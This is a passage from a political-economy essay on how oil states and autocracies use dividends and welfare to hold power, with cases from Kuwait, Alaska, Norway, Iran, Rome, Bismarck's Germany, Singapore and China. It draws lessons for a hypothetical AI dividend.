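Constant conflict between Kuwait's elected members of parliament and its appointed cabinet made it hard to pass laws. By April 2023 the country was on its seventh government in three years, according to TRT World's *Kuwait political crisis deepens as parliament dissolved, elections expected*. The new emir, Sheikh Meshal, dissolved parliament in May 2024, weeks after an election, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Mehr News' *پارلمان کویت منحل شد* quotes him as saying he would not allow anyone to exploit democracy to destroy the country. Earlier emirs had also ruled without parliament, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986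 to 1992.

Kuwait's government now makes laws by decree. In March 2025 it gave itself the power to borrow up to 30 billion dinars, almost $100 billion, after parliament had gone years without passing a debt law. In August 2026 Decree-Law 79 (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026) took the vote from naturalised citizens, who could previously vote 30 years after gaining citizenship. The authorities have also taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people in recent years (Deutschlandfunk, *Kuwait entzieht eingebürgerten Bewohnern Wahlrecht*, 2026). In September, the country's highest court of appeal sentenced many of the former members of parliament to prison (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, *Kuwait*, 2026).

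The four-year limit would run out in May 2028, and the emir could restore parliament before then or extend the suspension. Kuwaitis still have their state jobs and free services, but they have lost the elected members who protected them. Kuwait shows that people can receive a good income from oil and still want power, and that a ruler with his own source of money can take that power back.

### Who was left out?

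Most people who live in Kuwait never had a claim to the oil money. About 70% of residents are foreigners, mainly workers from South Asia and other Arab countries. The figure is nearly 90% in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and around 40% in Saudi Arabia. Foreigners build the houses, clean the offices and look after the children, but they can't vote, rarely become citizens and don't qualify for most benefits.

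Sharing oil revenue only with citizens makes it cheaper for a state to be generous. Suppose a state has $30 billion of oil revenue to share and 5 million residents, of whom 1.5 million are citizens. It can pay each citizen $20,000, but it could pay only $6,000 each if it included every resident. Figures for oil wealth per citizen can therefore make a Gulf state look more generous to its residents than it is.

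Migrants also have very little leverage. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to live in the country depended on one employer, and workers who left a job without permission could be arrested and deported. Several Gulf states have loosened these rules, but governments can still expel foreigners who strike or protest. Citizens lose leverage too, because a strike by citizens threatens the economy less if foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Ross's 2015 review mentions research by David Bearce and Jennifer Laks Hutnick suggesting that immigration to oil states may help governments block democratic movements.

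Many migrants go to the Gulf because they still earn far more there than they would at home. But governments can easily take more from them when money is short. From July 2017 Saudi Arabia charged foreign workers 100 riyals a month for each family member living with them, and the fee rose to 400 riyals by 2020. A worker with a spouse and two children then owed 1,200 riyals ($320) a month. The government had reversed cuts for its Saudi employees within a few months, but it went ahead with these increases.

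Some people who think of themselves as Kuwaiti are also outside the system. Around 100,000 *bidoon* (Arabic for "without") have no recognised nationality, although many of their families have lived in Kuwait for generations. The government has also recently revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of others. A promise to share wealth with all citizens is worth less if the government can decide who is a citizen.

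### Why do some oil dictators share and others not?

Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the west coast of Africa, had about as much resource income per person as Oman between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 a year. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares the two countries to show how differently autocrats can spend such income. Both were very poor in 1970, and each then had one ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

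The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which became a large oil producer only in the mid-1990s, while Oman began exporting oil in 1967. Still, 15 years of oil money should have paid for much better clinics, but most of it stayed with a small group around President Teodoro Obiang, who took power in a coup in 1979. In 2014 his son, who has since become vice-president, agreed to give up about $30 million of assets in the United States, including a mansion in Malibu, to settle a corruption case. French courts later convicted him of laundering embezzled public money.

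Population size affects what a ruler can offer. Ten billion dollars of oil revenue is $10,000 each for a million people but only $100 each for 100 million. Nigeria could not copy Kuwait even if its leaders wanted to. But population size doesn't explain Equatorial Guinea, which has fewer people than Oman and had similar resource income per head.

The institutions a country has before it gains oil seem to matter more for whether it is democratic than for whether its rulers share the money. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that gained oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Oil usually reduced democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong, as it was in Norway. Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, may be another exception. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not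 transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts. Oman's ruler shared oil money even though the country had no democracy and hardly any public services in 1970, so good institutions cannot be the reason he did.

Eibl and Hertog think the main difference was an organised threat to the ruler. In the 1960s, rebels in the Omani region of Dhofar began a war that became a Marxist campaign to overthrow the Gulf's monarchies. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970 with British help, fought the rebels but also built schools, clinics and roads to win over their supporters. Eibl and Hertog argue that without such a threat, an oil-rich ruler has little reason to spend on the public. Healthy and educated citizens add little to the revenue of a government funded by oil, and they may be better at organising against it.

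They tested this on countries around the world. In oil states that faced an organised movement to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without one. Inequality in health care and education also fell. Such movements did not have this effect in countries without oil, where governments found it harder to afford both soldiers and schools. Separatist movements did not have this effect either, probably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country.

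This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that elites will pay people who can threaten them. But oil makes it easier to buy off a revolt only if it adds proportionately more to what the ruler can pay than to what the rebels could gain. In the earlier example, with transfers of at most $10,000 a year, money alone prevented a revolt only if threats came in at least 56% of years. If oil doubled the maximum transfer to $20,000, that threshold would fall to 22%. But rebels who won would also get the oil, and if that doubled their yearly gain from $6,000 to $12,000, the threshold would return to 56%.

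Rulers also differ in how many supporters they need. Obiang could stay in power with the help of relatives, senior officials and the security forces, while foreign companies produced the oil offshore. He did not need taxes or many workers, so a health service would mostly have helped people whose support he did not need. Qaboos needed ordinary Dhofaris to stop helping the rebels, and soldiers alone could not make them do that.

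The war in Dhofar was over by 1976, but Oman kept expanding its public services for decades. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to unite around.

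## Do people who receive dividends defend them?

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The payment is popular, but the governor halved it in 2016. Alaskans haven't received a full payment since, even though they elect both the governor and the legislators who decide the amount.

### How Alaska's dividend began

In 1969, oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for the right to drill at Prudhoe Bay, several times what the state then spent in a year. The state spent the money within a few years, and many residents thought politicians had wasted it. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to save part of the oil income the state would soon receive.

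The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* gives the text of the amendment, which requires the state to put at least 25% of its royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into a Permanent Fund. The state can use the fund's principal only for investments that earn income. The earnings go to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". In April 2026 the fund held $89.3 billion.

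The amendment did not mention a dividend. The governor at the time, Jay Hammond, wanted one because he thought residents would protect the fund from politicians if they got money from it every year. The legislature created the dividend by ordinary law in 1980, the same year it abolished the state income tax.

The law also set a formula under which the state would add up the fund's realised profits over five years, take 10.5% of the total, and divide that share equally among eligible residents. If five years of profits came to $15 billion, for example, the state would set aside $1.575 billion, and 630,000 recipients would get $2,500 each.

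Hammond's plan seemed to work for a long time. In 1999 the state asked voters whether, after paying dividends, it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, and 83% said no.

### The 2016 cut

Alaska had neither an income tax nor a state sales tax, so when oil prices collapsed after mid-2014, it lost most of the money it could freely spend. *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds* (Bohrer, 2017) reports that the dividend formula called for nearly $1.4 billion in payments in 2016. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of this, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary for Alaskans to keep getting dividends.

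A state senator and two former senators sued. The Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017) explains that their case relied on the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend law did provide otherwise, so the state had to pay dividends automatically and the governor had nothing to veto.

In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the dividend needs an appropriation, a spending decision that legislators make each year and the governor can veto, regardless of the dividend formula. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state from reserving particular revenue for a particular purpose, so that legislators can decide each year what the state needs most. The court found that the 1976 amendment made an exception for the oil money going into the fund, but not for the fund's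 earnings, which pay for the dividend.

The constitution makes the commitment problem a legal one. It bars a legislature from committing the next legislature's revenue, which a reliable dividend would require.

| Year | Payment | Year | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2024 | $1,702 |
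| 2019 | $1,606 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2020 | $992 | 2026 | $1,200 |

Alaska's dividend formula is still in the law, but legislators now negotiate the amount. Under the formula, the 2025 dividend would have been about $3,900, according to Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*. The state paid $1,000, which KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) calls the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation.

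Must Read Alaska also argues that dividends rise in election years. From 2017 to 2026, they averaged about $1,756 in years with state elections and $1,226 in other years. Most of the difference comes from 2022, when oil prices were also very high, and the lowest payment in the period came in an election year, 2020. So elections may raise dividends a little, but they have not brought back the formula.

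The negotiations in 2026 were typical. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,600 per person, and a state House committee raised it to $3,800. According to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), paying that much would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion in emergency savings, and spending those savings required a three-quarters vote in both chambers. The House dropped the plan and voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend, as KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports. After talks with the Senate, the dividend came to $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy costs.

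### Why did voters keep the fund but lose the formula?

Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal, and changing the constitution requires a public vote. The dividend formula has no such protection. A simple majority of legislators can also spend the fund's accumulated earnings, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Release the 2025 Annual Report*.

Voters can't easily fix this themselves. Legislators must approve a constitutional amendment by a two-thirds vote in each chamber before the public can vote on it. Alaskans can propose ordinary laws by petition, but the constitution doesn't let them use petitions to spend state money.

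Alaskans have tried to defend the dividend by electing different politicians. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends and return what Walker had cut. In 2019, to help pay for this, Dunleavy vetoed hundreds of millions of dollars in other spending, including much of the state university's funding. Opponents began a campaign to remove him from office, and he reversed many of the cuts. That year's dividend was $1,606, about half of what the formula required.

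So voters may want a larger dividend but not the sacrifices it would require. The fund's yearly transfer to the state, now $3.8 billion, makes up about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can freely spend, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). With 600,000 recipients, a $3,900 dividend would take about $2.3 billion of that transfer. A $1,000 dividend would take $600 million, leaving $1.7 billion more for schools, health care and everything else.

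Alaska could bring back its income tax instead of cutting the dividend, but people with high incomes have a reason to prefer the cut. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs every family of four $4,000. That is 10% of income for a family that earns $40,000, but only 1% for one that earns $400,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would take far more from the richer family.

In 2022, about 70% of Alaskan voters rejected a convention to revise the state constitution, which some supporters had wanted partly to protect the dividend. Voters passed up a chance to secure it, but many opponents were worried about other subjects, such as abortion, so the vote is weak evidence of how Alaskans felt about the dividend.

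### Norway: a fund without a dividend

Norway has a much larger oil fund, worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, but it doesn't pay individuals a dividend. The government transfers some of the money to its budget each year to help pay for public services and pensions. Under a rule that parliament accepted in 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they first estimated at 4% of the fund and lowered to 3% in 2017.

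Three per cent of $2 trillion is $60 billion, or about $10,700 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. Norway could therefore pay everyone slightly more than Ana and Ben receive, but only by raising taxes or cutting services.

The spending rule is a political agreement, and a majority in parliament could abandon it at any time. The Progress Party won many votes in the 2000s by promising to spend more of the oil money. But it accepted the rule when it joined the government in 2013, and it was still in office when the government lowered the limit to 3%.

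The rule has been fairly easy to follow so far. In 2001 the fund held about 600 billion kroner, so 4% was 24 billion. By late 2025 it held more than 20 trillion, so 3% was over 600 billion. Norwegian politicians could follow the rule and still spend far more oil money than their predecessors, while Alaska's legislators had to decide what to cut.

Norway's experience suggests that a fund can survive without a dividend to make people defend it. That doesn't prove Hammond wrong about Alaska, where politicians had already spent one windfall. Norway was a well-established democracy with high taxes before it found oil, and its citizens were used to asking what the government did with their money.

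### Iran: a payment that inflation wore away

Until December 2010, Iran used its oil and gas wealth to keep energy and bread very cheap. Drivers paid about 10 US cents for a litre of rationed petrol. The government then quadrupled that price, raised many others, and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials (about $45) a month. It put the first payments into people's bank accounts in advance, but blocked withdrawals until the day prices rose. There was little protest. The payments were worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income.

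The government then left the payment at 455,000 rials for more than 11 years. This rough calculation uses annual consumer price inflation to estimate what it could still buy:

| Year | Monthly payment (rials) | Value in 2010 prices (rials) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 455,000 | 455,000 |
| 2013 | 455,000 | About 210,000 |
| 2016 | 455,000 | About 150,000 |
| 2018 | 455,000 | About 115,000 |
| 2021 | 455,000 | About 45,000 |
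| 2022 | 3,000,000 for most recipients | About 200,000 |

By 2021 the payment had lost around 90% of its value. The government increased it in May 2022, when it was cutting subsidies again, this time on imported food. Even after the increase, most recipients got less than half of the original payment's value. The poorest got 4 million rials, about 60% of the original value.

Iranians wanted to keep the money. In 2014 the government asked people who didn't need it to give it up, and about 73 million out of 77 million registered to continue. They also resisted sudden losses. When the government raised petrol prices overnight in November 2019, protests broke out across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. But inflation shrank the cash payment without the government having to announce a cut, so there was no obvious moment for people to oppose one. An AI dividend fixed in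 dollars would lose value in the same way, though much more slowly at American rates of inflation.

### Do people watch tax money more closely?

Rentier state theory predicts that people pay more attention to a government that taxes them. If this is right, citizens who live on dividends might not notice or care what happens to the rest of the money. Several researchers have tested this with experiments.

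*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) studied 1,863 adults in 93 villages in Blora, a poor farming district in Indonesia that expected new income from oil. Canvassers visited people at home and paid them about half a day's wage to take part. They gave some people, chosen at random, 14,000 rupiah and then took back 4,000 as a "tax" towards a model of the district's budget. They gave the others 10,000 rupiah, took nothing back, and explained that most of the budget came from the central government and natural resources. Everyone kept 10,000 rupiah and saw a budget of the same size.

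Paying the tax made people slightly more curious about how the district spent its budget. Among those who paid, 81% said they wanted to learn more, compared with 76% of those who paid nothing. Everyone also got a postcard to tell the government that they were satisfied or that it should do better. To send it, they had to take it to a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away. The tax made no difference to how many did so (78% and 79% in the two groups).

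Paler also told a random half of the participants how the district spent its money, including that only about 30% went on programmes and services for citizens. The table shows the percentage who sent a card asking the government to do better, minus the percentage who sent one saying they were satisfied.

| | Paid no tax | Paid the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about spending | 71 | 77 |
| Told about spending | 78 | 75 |

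When people did not see the spending figures, those who had paid the tax were more critical than those who had paid nothing. Showing the figures removed this difference by making the people who had paid nothing more critical. In this case, learning how the government used the money had about as much effect as paying the tax.

A small pretend tax may be a weak test, though. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel studied a real tax in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began collecting a property tax that almost nobody had paid before. It first sent collectors to a random selection of neighbourhoods, where they registered each house and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly a day's income for a typical household.

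Weigel later surveyed 2,913 property owners in 356 neighbourhoods and invited them to attend a public meeting with officials or fill in a form evaluating the government and take it to a box in the city centre. In neighbourhoods without collectors, 16% did at least one. The tax campaign raised this by five percentage points, or 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. On average, eight months had passed since the collectors' visit.

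But the campaign persuaded only about 12% of owners to pay, and those who paid were no more likely to take part than those who didn't. If people took part because they had lost money and wanted something for it, those who paid should have taken part more. Weigel thinks the evidence best fits bargaining, in which people use the government's need for their money to demand something in return. At one meeting, a resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" The campaign also convinced people that the government had more money and wasted less of it, which may have made taking part seem more worthwhile.

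ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, points out that the study covers only people's first contact with a tax, so the effect might fade as they get used to paying. Three-quarters of those who came to the meetings were men.

### Can ownership replace taxation?

People might care just as much about untaxed money if they thought it was theirs. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Uganda with a game. One player, the leader, split a fund of 10 units with another, the citizen. Before seeing the leader's decision, the citizen chose the smallest share they would accept. If the leader offered less, the citizen paid 1 unit and the leader lost 4. The 1,032 citizens played for real money.

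Citizens who had paid part of their earnings into the fund as a tax demanded 0.42 units more than those who had not been taxed. In another version, where the money came from oil, researchers told some citizens that 5 of the 10 units represented their own share. These citizens demanded 0.44 units more, even though they had never held the money. The same message about foreign aid raised demands by 0.40 units. Telling people that oil money belonged to all Ugandans had no clear effect.

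In this game, giving people a personal share worked about as well as taxing them. A similar game in Ghana also found that a tax made citizens more demanding, but it did not test the effect of telling people that untaxed money was theirs.

The effect was much weaker outside the game. In a national survey in Uganda, de la Cuesta and colleagues told some heads of household how much oil or aid money their family would have received if the government had divided it equally, then asked them to plan how they would have spent it. The exercise increased people's sense that the money belonged to them by about 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate change.

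The researchers then offered everyone several ways to act, such as sending a message to an official, choosing an anti-corruption charity to receive a donation, or paying for a text message to get information about spending. Among the 845 people analyzed, an index of these actions rose by 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. People who had felt politically powerless seemed to become more active, though that result is uncertain, and those who had felt more powerful became slightly less active, if anything. The researchers suggest that learning how much money their families had missed out on may have discouraged some people.

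Taxes may not prompt much more public scrutiny of spending than other revenue does, at least in Ghana and Uganda, so dividends may have little lost scrutiny to make up for. In *Taxation without Representation?*, by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, about half of the participants in the two countries were willing to sign petitions and donate money to scrutinise public spending. They were no more willing when the revenue came from taxes than when it came from oil or aid. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) offers two possible reasons: people may not notice taxes included in prices, and many already feel that all public money is theirs.

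These results suggest that the government should give each person a specific share of an AI dividend. When politicians say a fund belongs to the nation, the message is like telling Ugandans that the oil belongs to all of them. An account showing Ana's name and balance is closer to the message that worked. Publishing what the fund earned and how managers spent it could also help, as it did in Indonesia.

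But calling the money Ana's doesn't give her the bargaining power that taxpayers have. Residents of Kananga could refuse to pay, and most did, so the government had a reason to listen. In the Ugandan game, citizens could punish a leader with certainty and at a known price. If an AI company or a state with its own AI income pays Ana, she has nothing it needs that she could withhold. She may be angrier about a cut if she thinks the money is hers, but she still needs a vote, a court or some other way to make the payer respond.

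Ownership might also focus people's attention too narrowly on the size of their payments. Alaskans follow their dividend closely, but they can't judge from it whether the state is managing its oil competently. Someone with an AI dividend would quickly notice if it fell from $10,000 to $9,000. They would have less reason to ask how the company tests its models, and they might oppose a safety rule that reduced the payment.

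## Have rulers without oil used welfare to keep power?

Rulers without oil have also given people benefits while keeping most decisions for themselves. Roman emperors handed out grain, Otto von Bismarck gave German workers insurance, Singapore's ruling party built most of the country's homes, and China pays a minimum income to some of its poor. Several of these programmes long outlived the rulers who started them. But the programmes did not always win loyalty, and Bismarck's insurance seems to have helped the party he wanted to weaken.

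### Rome: free grain, fewer elections

Rome's grain programme began while ordinary citizens could still vote on laws. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, an elected tribune, passed a law that let citizens buy grain every month at a fixed price, probably about 33 kg for two silver coins. *The Background to the Grain Law of Gaius Gracchus* (Garnsey and Rathbone, 1985) argues that he was partly responding to real food shortages, after wars and bad harvests in the provinces that fed the city. Any citizen, rich or poor, could buy the grain, and even Piso, who had led the opposition to the law, came to claim his share.

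Gracchus's opponents later used the programme too. Rushmer finds in *Fruits of Empire* that most known grain laws came from politicians outside the populist camp, who wanted stability. In 62 BC the conservative Cato feared that Julius Caesar was winning over the poor, so he persuaded the Senate to give more of them grain. Plutarch thought this removed the danger, according to his *Life of Cato the Younger*. In 58 BC the tribune Clodius made the grain free.

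Men who had taken power with an army found it easier to cut the rations. Sulla abolished them in about 81 BC, and two consuls restored them in 73 BC, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feeding the City*. Caesar cut the number of recipients from 320,000 to 150,000, as Suetonius reports in *The Life of Julius Caesar*.

Under Augustus, the first Roman emperor, a little over 200,000 men received grain. With their families, they came to about 520,000 people, or between half and two-thirds of Rome's population. That was only about 1% of the empire's population of perhaps 50 million.

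Augustus wanted to end the programme because he thought it led people to neglect farming. Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus*, quotes him as saying he kept it because he was sure someone would one day revive it to win popularity. A payment can therefore last even if nobody trusts the ruler, because stopping it would give a rival something to offer.

Tacitus writes in *The Annals* that Augustus won over the army with gifts and the people with cheap grain while he took over the work of the Senate, the magistrates and the law. But the grain had already been free for about 30 years, so Augustus could not have gained much by introducing it. In AD 14 his successor, Tiberius, moved the election of senior magistrates called praetors from the people to the Senate. Tacitus writes that the people responded only with "idle murmurs". Their muted response is weak evidence that grain had won their consent,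 because the emperor already chose the most important winners, so voters lost little.

The crowd could still win concessions from emperors when food was short. Ancient texts collected in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Emperor and the Plebs* describe people shouting abuse and throwing bread at the emperor Claudius during a shortage. He escaped through a back door, then promised to cover grain merchants' losses in storms and paid people to build ships. Crowds with other demands were less successful. When people gathered to stop the execution of a large group of slaves, Nero lined the road with soldiers so that the execution could go ahead.

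Soldiers also did better than civilians when emperors gave out money. Augustus records in *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus* that in 29 BC he gave 400 sesterces to each man among Rome's common people and 1,000 to each of about 120,000 former soldiers in his colonies. Selectorate theory would predict this, because armies and guards removed emperors far more often than crowds did.

Rome handed out grain, and later bread, for more than four centuries after Augustus, but the people did not regain the power to elect magistrates and pass laws.

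### Germany: insurance and a ban on socialists

In October 1878 the German parliament passed Chancellor Bismarck's law banning socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers, although socialists could still stand for election as individuals. The government then introduced compulsory health insurance for industrial workers in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889.

Jacobin's *Why the Early German Socialists Opposed the World's First Modern Welfare State* (2019) presents the ban and the insurance as two halves of one plan to defeat the workers' movement. That was an important motive, but there were others. *Problem Pressure* mentions gaps in employers' liability law and the failings of the old poor relief system. Most parties already supported some form of social insurance, though not the centralised version Bismarck wanted.

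The Social Democrats' share of the vote fell after the ban and then more than tripled:

| Election | Social Democrats' vote | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 9.1% | Before the ban |
| 1878 | 7.6% | A few months before the ban |
| 1881 | 6.1% | Ban in force, no insurance yet |
| 1884 | 9.7% | Health and accident laws passed |
| 1887 | 10.1% | Both schemes operating |
| 1890 | 19.7% | Pension law passed, ban about to expire |

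From 1890 onwards they won more votes than any other party, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the German Reichstag 1871–1890*. In January 1890, parliament refused to make the ban permanent, and in March Bismarck lost his job.

The party might have grown anyway, because Germany was gaining factory workers quickly. Felix Kersting tried to separate the effect of health insurance from this trend, in a study described in the Berlin School of Economics' *How Bismarck's Welfare Reform Boosted Support for the Socialist Movement*. He allowed for differences in the share of manual workers and checked that places more and less affected by the reform had been voting along similar lines before it. He found that the insurance increased the socialist vote. Being one standard deviation more exposed to the reform had an effect equal to about 80% of the party's average gain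 between the elections just before and after it. The parties that supported Bismarck tended to lose those votes.

The scheme's design may help explain this. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions to local sickness funds and elected two-thirds of the representatives who ran them. Socialists came to run many of these funds, which gave their banned movement paid jobs and a legal way to meet workers. Bismarck had offered insurance as a substitute for political power, but the scheme gave workers a little power over the insurance itself.

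The insurance helped workers. *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline* (Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung, 2019) compares occupations that the law covered with others that it didn't, and finds that the insurance reduced deaths, mostly from infectious diseases, even though doctors had no antibiotics and few vaccines. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bismarck tried to end socialism's grip* (2017) reports the paper's estimate that the insurance had reduced deaths among manual workers by 8.9% by the end of the nineteenth century. The system survived several changes of regime, and the Netherlands, Belgium and France kept versions of it that Germany had imposed during the Second World War.

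Votes are only one measure of whether Bismarck succeeded. The Social Democrats became less revolutionary as they grew, and in 1914 they voted to fund the war. Insurance may have contributed by giving workers something to lose, but so did rising wages and the party's success at elections.

### Singapore: homes, savings and one ruling party

The People's Action Party (PAP) has won every general election in Singapore since 1959. When it took office, many people lived in crowded shophouses or squatter settlements. A new housing board built more than 50,000 flats in its first five years and began selling them on 99-year leases in 1964. Around three-quarters of residents now live in public flats, and most of them own the lease.

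Since 1968, people have been able to buy public flats with their compulsory savings in the Central Provident Fund, which the British colonial government created in 1955. Workers and employers both pay into an account in the worker's name. For most workers under 55, contributions total 37% of wages, up to a ceiling. The money for a flat therefore comes largely from the buyer's own earnings.

The government counted votes honestly but made it hard for opponents to win. In February 1963 the authorities arrested more than 100 left-wing politicians, union leaders and others, and held many of them for years without trial. Later governments sued opposition politicians for defamation, restricted the press and redrew constituencies shortly before elections.

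Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister until 1990, wrote in his memoirs that he wanted people to own their homes because he thought voters in capital cities tended to turn against governments and homeowners would make the country more stable. Singapore introduced conscription in 1967, and Lee also wanted the parents of conscripts to own part of the country their sons would have to defend.

Singapore's government also needed its citizens as workers. The country had no oil and hardly any farmland, so it relied on foreign companies, which came for a healthy, disciplined and increasingly skilled workforce. Government spending on housing and schools therefore led to economic growth and more tax revenue. Oil-funded rulers have much less to gain from such spending.

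The PAP sometimes used housing to put pressure on voters. Before the 1997 election, Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong said that constituencies that supported the party would be renovated first. The PAP's share of the vote rose from 61% to 65%, but the constituencies of Hougang and Potong Pasir re-elected their opposition members. Voters there risked waiting longer for new lifts, but not losing their flats.

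Voters could also put pressure on the PAP. In 1984 a government committee proposed making people wait until 60, instead of 55, to withdraw their savings. The party's vote share fell by about 13 percentage points in that December's election, partly because of other unpopular policies, and the government dropped the idea. In 1987 it introduced a less obvious restriction, requiring people to leave a minimum sum in their accounts at 55. After the PAP's vote share fell to 60% in 2011, its lowest since independence, the government began building far more flats.

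In 2025 the PAP won 65.6% of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats. Its housing policy and fast economic growth have probably both helped it, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Singaporeans have not been able to replace their government, but they can take away enough votes to worry it, so their benefits are safer than Ana's dividend.

### China: cash for people whom officials are watching

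China's minimum income programme, *Dibao*, is supposed to top up the income of any household below a locally set poverty line. It spread through the cities in the 1990s, when state firms were laying off millions of workers, and reached the whole countryside in 2007. At its peak in the early 2010s it covered more than 70 million people.

A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences found that only 20–30% of households entitled to Dibao received it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China’s dibao social safety net is being used to silence dissent*. The political scientist Jennifer Pan offers a partial explanation in her 2020 book *Welfare for Autocrats*. Local officials keep lists of "targeted" people whom they consider likely to cause trouble, such as former prisoners and persistent petitioners. Pan found that officials were more likely to give Dibao to people on these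 lists than to others who were just as poor.

She calls this "repressive assistance". A neighbourhood official who handles someone's benefit has a reason to visit, ask about their plans and find them work. The recipient comes to depend on the official, who can then ask them not to travel to Beijing with a complaint. The official also learns about any protest before the police might.

An earlier experiment by Pan, Jidong Chen and Yiqing Xu supports the idea that officials respond to threats. They sent requests for help with Dibao to more than 2,000 county governments through official websites. About a third of the counties answered an ordinary request. Requests that also said people might take collective action were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to get an answer, while describing the applicant as a loyal Communist Party member made no clear difference. The experiment measured only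 replies, so we don't know who would have been paid.

It is less clear whether the payments keep people quiet. *Repressing with Social Assistance*, a chapter of Pan's book, examines this using a national survey and news announcements about the programme. The aid may not have reduced protest and similar activity among targeted people on average, though it seemed to deter some individuals from particular actions. The effect is hard to measure because officials choose people who are already more likely to protest.

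The policy may also create new opponents. USC US-China Institute's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor* summarises Pan's finding that the policy makes the government look less competent and can provoke unrest among people who are refused benefits. A poor family that has never complained may see a troublesome neighbour get the money and conclude that complaining works.

### Do welfare programmes help autocrats survive?

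These four cases are well known partly because they are unusual, so wider comparisons are useful. In *The Autocratic Welfare State*, Knutsen and Rasmussen use data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s. They find that autocracies are as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, but their pensions cover a narrower group of people. They also find that autocracies with pensions are less likely to collapse than those without.

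Their explanation is that a pension helps a ruler solve the commitment problem with important supporters, such as soldiers and civil servants. A cash bonus rewards them only once, whereas a pension gives them a legal claim for decades, and any cut is obvious to everyone with a claim. They then have a reason to keep the regime in place. But governments that can run a pension system may also be better organised in other ways that help them survive, which is hard to rule out completely.

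Bismarck's insurance differs from this pattern because much of the money went to workers who supported his opponents. Knutsen and Rasmussen's argument is mostly about rulers who use welfare to reward supporters, but rulers can also use it to calm opponents. China's programme is aimed partly at potential opponents, and the evidence that it calms them is mixed.

Fear of enemies seems to make governments spend more. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) studies social policy after the Russian Revolution. It estimates how likely revolution looked in each country using measures such as whether the country had representatives at the 1919 founding meeting of the Communist International. Governments facing a greater threat expanded social policy more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. Norway, one of the main examples, already had elections, so even elected governments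 can need a threat to persuade them to expand social policy.

Autocrats also give away land. Albertus shows in *Autocracy and Redistribution* that land redistribution has been more common under dictatorship than under democracy, which is surprising if one expects the poor to win redistribution by voting. He argues that a dictator may redistribute land to destroy a rival elite. Large landowners have money, local influence and often friends in the army, so a ruler who takes their estates removes a threat and gains land to give to peasants who might otherwise rebel.

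The main example in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution Under Autocracy* is Peru, where a military government expropriated about 15,000 properties between 1968 and 1980. The landowners lost much of their power. But in 1975 another general overthrew Juan Velasco, the general who had begun the reform, and in 1980 the army handed power to an elected government. Many peasants kept the land long after military rule ended.

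Mexico's ruling party was more careful to keep recipients dependent. Over several decades it distributed about half the country's land, much of it to village communities called *ejidos*. Until 1992 their members could not legally sell or mortgage the land, so they usually needed the state for credit. The party governed until 2000. The ban on sales protected farmers from losing their land to creditors, but it also kept them from cashing out, as a ban on selling AI shares would.

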